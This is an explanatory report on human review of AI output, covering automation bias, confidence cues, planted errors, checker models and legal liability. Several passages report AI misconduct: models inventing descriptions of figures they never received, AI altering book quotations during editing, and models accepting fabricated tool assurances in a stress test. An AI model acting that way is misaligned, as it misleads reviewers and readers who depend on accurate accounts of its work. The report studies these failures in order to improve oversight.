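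Links to source passages can't correct errors in the source itself, such as a false diagnosis already in a record or an interpreter's mistranslation. Reviewers may also reject some correct statements that combine several passages, because no single passage supports the whole statement. Software usually chooses the linked passage, and it may choose one that shares a few words with the claim but doesn't support it.

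### Confidence displays

A confidence display tries to show the reader which parts of an answer are uncertain, for example by using the probability the model gave each word. In Bo's experiment, the screen marked words in strong red if the model gave them a probability below about 37%, and in pale pink if it gave them between about 37% and 61%.

A word can be improbable for harmless reasons. A model may give "large", "big" and "sizeable" each a low probability because any of them would fit, even when the fact itself is not uncertain. It may also give a high probability to a false statement that is common in its training text. Bo's participants learned that red meant "uncertain" but not how the software had calculated the uncertainty.

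Highlighting reduced the share of bad advice that people followed from 56% to 38%, but the share of good advice they followed also fell, from 66% to 52%. If these rates held in 1,000 disagreements between a person and a model whose advice is good 90% of the time, the person would follow 18 fewer pieces of bad advice with highlighting but reject 126 more pieces of good advice. The drop in good advice followed was not statistically significant, so the true drop could be much smaller. Still, a method that looks good when half of the advice is wrong may do more harm than good with an accurate tool.

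Wording may work better than colours. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, using less certain language when confidence was low. This narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the answers were and how accurate they really were.

#### A traffic light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a confidence display on 72 doctors with training in AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

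Doctors in the control group saw only the recommendations. Those in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. Below that, they saw a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models.

The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Assessors marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Under the scoring rules in Syfrah (2026), the most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible alternative, relevant finding or sensible next step earned at most one. The gain may therefore come from a fairly small number of doctors who changed their final diagnosis.

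According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva under the same title, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if the rating was 100%, and orange in between. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three would be rating recommendations from its own model.

The result is encouraging, particularly because training alone had not protected doctors in the first trial. But all the doctors in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure, the traffic light or the combination helped. It also can't show whether doctors used the information in the rating or just looked again because they saw a coloured light. A group that saw randomly coloured lights would have helped to answer this.

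The overall score combines faulty and sound recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the cues made doctors reject good advice. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, it would be about 15 points on each. The gain on those cases could also have been larger, offset by a small loss on the sound ones. Or green lights might have made doctors more confident in good advice, which would reduce underreliance without catching any errors.

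Finally, the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Other models may detect an altered recommendation more easily than a mistake that ChatGPT makes naturally, since models often make the same mistakes. If the light turned green because the models shared a mistake, the doctor would be more likely to accept it.

A rating based on general medical knowledge would also do little to catch most fabrications in records. The London patient's summary was medically consistent, so a model would probably not have turned the light red without also seeing the original letter.

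### Planted test errors

Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, so an organisation can plant some to make them more common. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The software afterwards displays a message that the weapon was a test. A clinic could similarly add an invented allergy to one draft in ten and reveal it when the doctor tries to sign.

The earlier example of a reviewer who scores each draft by how suspicious it looks illustrates how much planted errors could help. With ten faulty drafts in 1,000, that reviewer made the fewest total mistakes by catching only one of the ten. If the organisation adds 100 drafts with planted errors, 10% of all drafts are faulty and the best threshold for flagging a draft falls from 3.3 to 2.1. The reviewer then catches between four and five of the ten real errors.

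The reviewer also rejects about 18 of the 990 sound drafts, compared with fewer than one before, and has 100 extra drafts to read. In this model, planted errors make the reviewer more suspicious but no better at telling good drafts from bad ones. The added suspicion is worthwhile for drug doses, but probably not for the wording of a newsletter.

Planted errors also let an organisation measure its detection rate. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 22% and 40%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers get better at finding the kinds of error they practise on, such as misspelled drug names.

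The method could also show that no one in a chain of reviewers has the evidence needed to catch an error. If an airline put a wrong torque value on a practice job card and all five readers approved it, the airline would learn that none of them checks the torque table. It should plant errors only in practice cards, because a planted error could end up in a real record even if someone notices it. In the London surgery, a member of staff noticed a false diagnosis but still saved the wrong version.

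### Automatic matching

Some checks need no judgement, so software can do them. A program can search a reporter's source documents for the exact words of each quotation. It can also look up each reference in a library database and compare the title, authors and year. Maxim Topaz's team used software to check more references in medical papers than any group of human reviewers could have checked.

Matching would have caught many of the false quotations in the newsroom cases, including the one attributed to Shambaugh and several in Rosenbaum's book, if the program had the source the writer named and searched it for the whole quotation.

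An automatic catalogue search could help reviewers catch invented book titles. A program that checks references must test each link and compare the cited title with the linked paper's title, since a fabricated reference can link to a real paper on another subject.

The program should run after the last use of AI, because AI can introduce errors into a text that was correct, as it did in the article on wildlife disease. A person is unlikely to recheck every quotation after each round of changes, but a program can do so in seconds.

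False alarms are common but usually take little effort to resolve. An exact search will flag translated quotations, omissions marked by dots and differences in punctuation, and a library database may not include an old book or a local report. The reporter can check most of them by opening the source, the step that was skipped in the original errors. The program should not delete anything automatically, because an unmatched quotation may be accurate.

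Matching is less useful when the source is speech. A program could flag a drug in a clinical note that isn't in the transcript, but it would miss the error if speech recognition had added the drug to the transcript. It would also miss the error if the scribe dropped "null" from a test result, because all the remaining words would be in the source. In a maintenance manual, the number 45 might appear on hundreds of pages, so the program would have to match the torque value to the right bolt.

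No comparison of words can establish that a person exists, so matching would not have exposed the invented art therapist.

### A second model as checker

Unlike exact matching, a language model can judge whether a source supports a claim even when the two are worded differently. Asking the original chatbot again is the simplest approach, but it seems to achieve little. In a small preliminary study by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 16 people first used ChatGPT as they wished and then tried follow-up prompts, such as telling it that it was wrong. Their final answers were the same in 44 of 47 cases.

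In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested models on papers that other people had submitted to a machine-learning conference, after planting 145 errors in 55 of them. Most of the errors contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, so the models needed no outside knowledge to catch them. In one example, a method was 2.25 times as fast in the results but 2.5 times as fast in the altered abstract.

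The two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when one more sentence told them to cross-check the paper's claims. Adding that sentence takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out, but the models still missed more than three-quarters of the errors.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. Given an ordinary request and only the text, one model found 36% of the contradictory numbers and the other found 1%. Neither found any statement that reversed a trend, such as one saying that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Half of the reviews based on text alone included fabricated descriptions of figures that the models had not received.

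The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably find many more of the errors. The models were also asked only for an ordinary review, and a model given that task may do little checking, as human peer reviewers often do. The study is therefore better evidence that a general request for a review won't produce a thorough check than that models can't do one.

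#### When models trust their tools

Models can also defer to other software, much as people defer to models. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had made up. The made-up notes included false assurances, which reported a safety check that the code lacked, and false alarms, which reported that an existing check was missing.

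The share of real flaws that models detected fell by up to 19 percentage points when they were given false assurances instead of true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. After a false alarm, a model tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, but it often accepted an assurance without looking. Models from four companies showed this pattern. The railway's procedure is similarly vulnerable to reassuring fakes.

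Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify worked in one set of tests but failed on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate request and then showing the model which notes were false worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. Another model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

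Although the experiment involved only code, it suggests a way to use a second model to check clinical notes and articles. The checker should receive one claim at a time with the original source, and be required to find the passage that supports the claim. Its prompt should not include a statement that someone has already verified the draft. A capable model given the hospital letter and the claim that the London patient had diabetes would probably have reported that nothing in the letter supported the claim. Given only Annie's summary, it would have found a list of medicines consistent with diabetes.

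Alharbi's detection rates exclude the sound statements that the models wrongly criticised, but these false alarms could determine whether a checker is useful. Suppose that two of 1,000 claims are fabrications, and that a checker finds 90% of fabrications but also flags 5% of sound claims. It will raise about 50 false alarms and catch fewer than two fabrications, so the reviewer will open roughly 28 sources unnecessarily for each fabrication found. That is much less work than checking all 1,000 claims, but after so many false alarms the reviewer may check the next flagged claim less carefully.

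## Legal duties to review AI output and liability for errors

The law sometimes requires a person to review AI output or rewards an organisation for arranging a review. These rules help reviewers most when they specify what evidence to check the output against, but few do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools and the AI in many medical devices. *Article 14* requires the companies that develop these systems, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable them to "remain aware" of it.

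Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since training people about it reduced only some of their errors in Skitka's experiments. The AI Act sets no minimum detection rate or review time. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

The hospital, rather than the software company, decides how many notes a doctor has to sign in an evening. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time.

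Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. Separate verification matters because the nurses at the children's hospital nearly always shared information when they double-checked a dose.

Neither article applies yet, because an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed both. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The table lists the new dates from the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) and the original dates from Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*.

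| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone uses, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers ordinary AI tools. Organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

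Article 14 may never cover many of the tools that produce fabrications. An ambient scribe that only drafts notes and a chatbot that a reporter uses to summarise a speech are probably not high-risk.

### Decision support that a doctor can check

US law excludes some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device, so its developers don't have to follow device regulations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from three weeks earlier.

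The software has to meet four criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the fourth is that one of the software's purposes must be to enable health professionals to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The criterion doesn't require evidence that health professionals actually review the basis, or that they catch errors when they do.

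The guidance recognises that doctors may lack time. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will now consider the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when it judges whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. Lawyers disagree about what this means for emergencies. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by the US law firm AGG, states that software for time-critical decisions remains a medical device. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the language that automatically classed such software as a device but left some in at least one place, perhaps by mistake.

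An AI scribe that only drafts notes makes no recommendation, so the fourth criterion offers little protection against an invented allergy. A doctor could see all the reasons for a treatment suggestion and still have no recording of the conversation to check the note against.

### Review as an alternative to a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required publishers in the EU to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform people about a matter of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

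Guidelines published by the European Commission (2026) in July make this exception fairly hard to qualify for. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spell-check, an automated review or a quick approval isn't enough, and neither is an editorial policy alone. If AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exception no longer applies. This addresses a problem described by Steven Rosenbaum, who said AI altered quotations in his book during editing.

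The fine for breaking the disclosure rule in Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The article does not require review, since a publisher can comply by labelling an article as AI-generated without checking it. A publisher that checked an article properly but missed a false quotation could also leave off the label without breaking the rule. The person misquoted would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

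To enforce the rule, regulators also have to find out what happened in the newsroom. The Belgian magazine publisher's notice described an editorial review that apparently never happened. Without that review, the publisher would not qualify for the exception, but a regulator who saw only the notice would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Signatures and certification in aviation

Aviation rules are more specific about evidence. The EU's Part-145 rules require a repair company to copy the manufacturer's maintenance data accurately onto its job cards or refer precisely to the relevant task in the manual. Authorised staff certify the aircraft for service after verifying that mechanics did the work properly. US rules require mechanics to follow the manufacturer's current manual or another method acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration, and a mechanic's signature approves only the work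 performed.

The job card with the made-up torque of 45 newton metres would therefore break the European rule whether a person or a model wrote it. The rule also specifies what a reviewer should compare the card with, unlike a duty to remain aware of automation bias. But a reviewer can still sign the finished card without opening the torque table, and the signature doesn't show whether they checked it.

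A regulator must also approve AI built into an aircraft or an air traffic system before it is used. The AI Act mostly leaves these systems to aviation law. Under the Omnibus, future aviation rules for AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, "into account".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. It covers ethics, how developers should test machine-learning systems, and how people should work with them. It concentrates on systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. Because it is mainly about AI that is part of an aviation system, it may do little about an engineer who pastes a manual into a general-purpose chatbot.

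### Who pays for the error

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline had to pay a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. He couldn't, according to another page on the airline's website, which the chatbot had linked to. Air Canada refused the refund and unsuccessfully argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

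A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning didn't depend on the chatbot's technology, which may not have included a language model, since the conversation took place in November 2022 and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked.

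A public body can lose a whole policy. On 23 June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced new funding conditions for programmes that aim to prevent teenage pregnancy. The conditions required every programme to teach "body literacy", described as an understanding of how a healthy body works. Two county governments and two non-profits sued.

On 19 August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* that the department had cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions", which he called a hallmark of AI-generated citations. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers could not find five of the seven cited articles as described. Two of the five seemed to be entirely made up, and three had titles similar to articles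 in other journals.

The judge did not establish that AI had produced the citations, and they were only one of several problems. He also found some conditions too vague to follow and saw no explanation for requiring every programme to teach abstinence. He concluded that the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for agency decisions that are unreasonable or poorly explained. The ruling therefore doesn't show that one fabricated reference would be enough to overturn a policy. The references mattered in this case because HHS had little other evidence. By law, most of the money must go to programmes that have already proved effective, and HHS acknowledged that standards for teaching body literacy barely existed.

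Cooper (2026), in *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from implementing the policy until he makes a final ruling. He didn't order HHS to restore the grants it had already terminated, because it was unclear whether his court had the power to do so. The order imposed no penalty on whoever had approved the citations.

Even people writing about false citations can get a source wrong. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a critical analysis of the HHS notices, attributes a quotation about the programme to the D.C. Circuit appeals court, but the ruling Crosscheck cites shows that the quotation came from the Ninth Circuit.

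#### Rules drafted with AI

US courts would apply the same standard to a transport safety rule that the Department of Transportation drafted with Gemini. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, sees two legal risks. A court could strike down a rule because it contained factual errors. A court could also decide that an agency that merely proofreads a model's draft has failed its duty to consider the issue itself, even if nobody finds an error. No court has ruled on the second argument, and challengers could use it only if they knew that the agency used AI.

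Agencies also use AI to analyze public comments on proposed rules. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a rule. Agencies must respond to significant comments, so an omission in an AI summary of the comments could be enough to invalidate the rule.

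In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) proposes that agencies shouldn't use a model's output when checking it takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but checking a claim that it fits all relevant decisions means doing the research again. To test how well a model summarizes public comments, agencies could run it on comments from past proposals and compare its summaries with their own earlier analysis. This is a sensible test, and hospitals and newsrooms could use it too.

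### Blaming the reviewer

Air Canada and HHS answered for their errors as organisations, but a rule that requires a particular person to sign off on AI output can shift the blame to someone who had little chance of catching the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

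After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with the victim's family. They charged the operator of its test car, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator had been looking at a phone, so this isn't a clear case of someone failing at an impossible task, but the safety board also blamed Uber's decisions. An inspector who approved a bolt tightened to an invented torque value would have a much better excuse if the job card was all they had to check it against.

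Critics also worry that a human check makes a poor system look acceptable. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter says too many people see human oversight as a panacea. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal by Ben Green to rely on institutional oversight instead. An organisation would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, subject to democratic review and approval. A hospital might then have to show that its doctors can catch an AI scribe's errors before buying it.

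The usual reply is that a named person has a reason to build better checks, whereas nobody may bother if responsibility is spread across an organisation. This is convincing when that person can change how the work is done. An editor-in-chief who is responsible for false quotations can require reporters to attach the source of each one, but a junior doctor who is responsible for an AI scribe's errors can't add recordings to the software or shorten the clinic's patient list.

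Responsibility should therefore rest mainly with whoever can improve the review of AI output, which is usually the organisation. EU law partly takes this approach for published text. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that the duty to label AI-generated text falls on the employer, not individual journalists, even when freelancers use AI on the employer's behalf.

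A clinic's incentive to check AI-drafted notes also depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. In the earlier example, checking each note was worthwhile if the average harm cost more than £6,400. If the clinic expects to pay only a tenth of the cost of any harm, leaving patients to bear the rest, the same check saves it money only when the average harm exceeds £64,000. A clinic that can pass the blame to the doctor who signed the note has even less reason to pay for checks.

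None of this excuses a reviewer who skips a check despite having the time and evidence to make it. It is reasonable to expect a reporter to compare a quotation with a two-page blog post.

### Whether legal duties raise detection

No study seems to have tested whether any of these laws makes reviewers catch more errors. Article 14 doesn't apply yet, and the disclosure rule for publishers is only four months old.

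Experiments on accountability are the closest evidence, and their results are mixed. Skitka and colleagues found that students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors with an automated aid. But when Mosier and colleagues tried something similar with professional pilots, they found no significant effect. The pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. This may mean that a sense of responsibility helps but is hard to impose, or that careful pilots are more likely to report feeling responsible.

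Mandatory checks have a similarly weak record. The required double-checks at the children's hospital had no significant link with fewer errors. Lawyers had a duty to verify their citations long before chatbots existed, and judges can punish those who don't, yet Charlotin's list of court decisions involving fabricated material has kept growing. The duty may have prevented some fabrications, but even with penalties it hasn't stopped them all.
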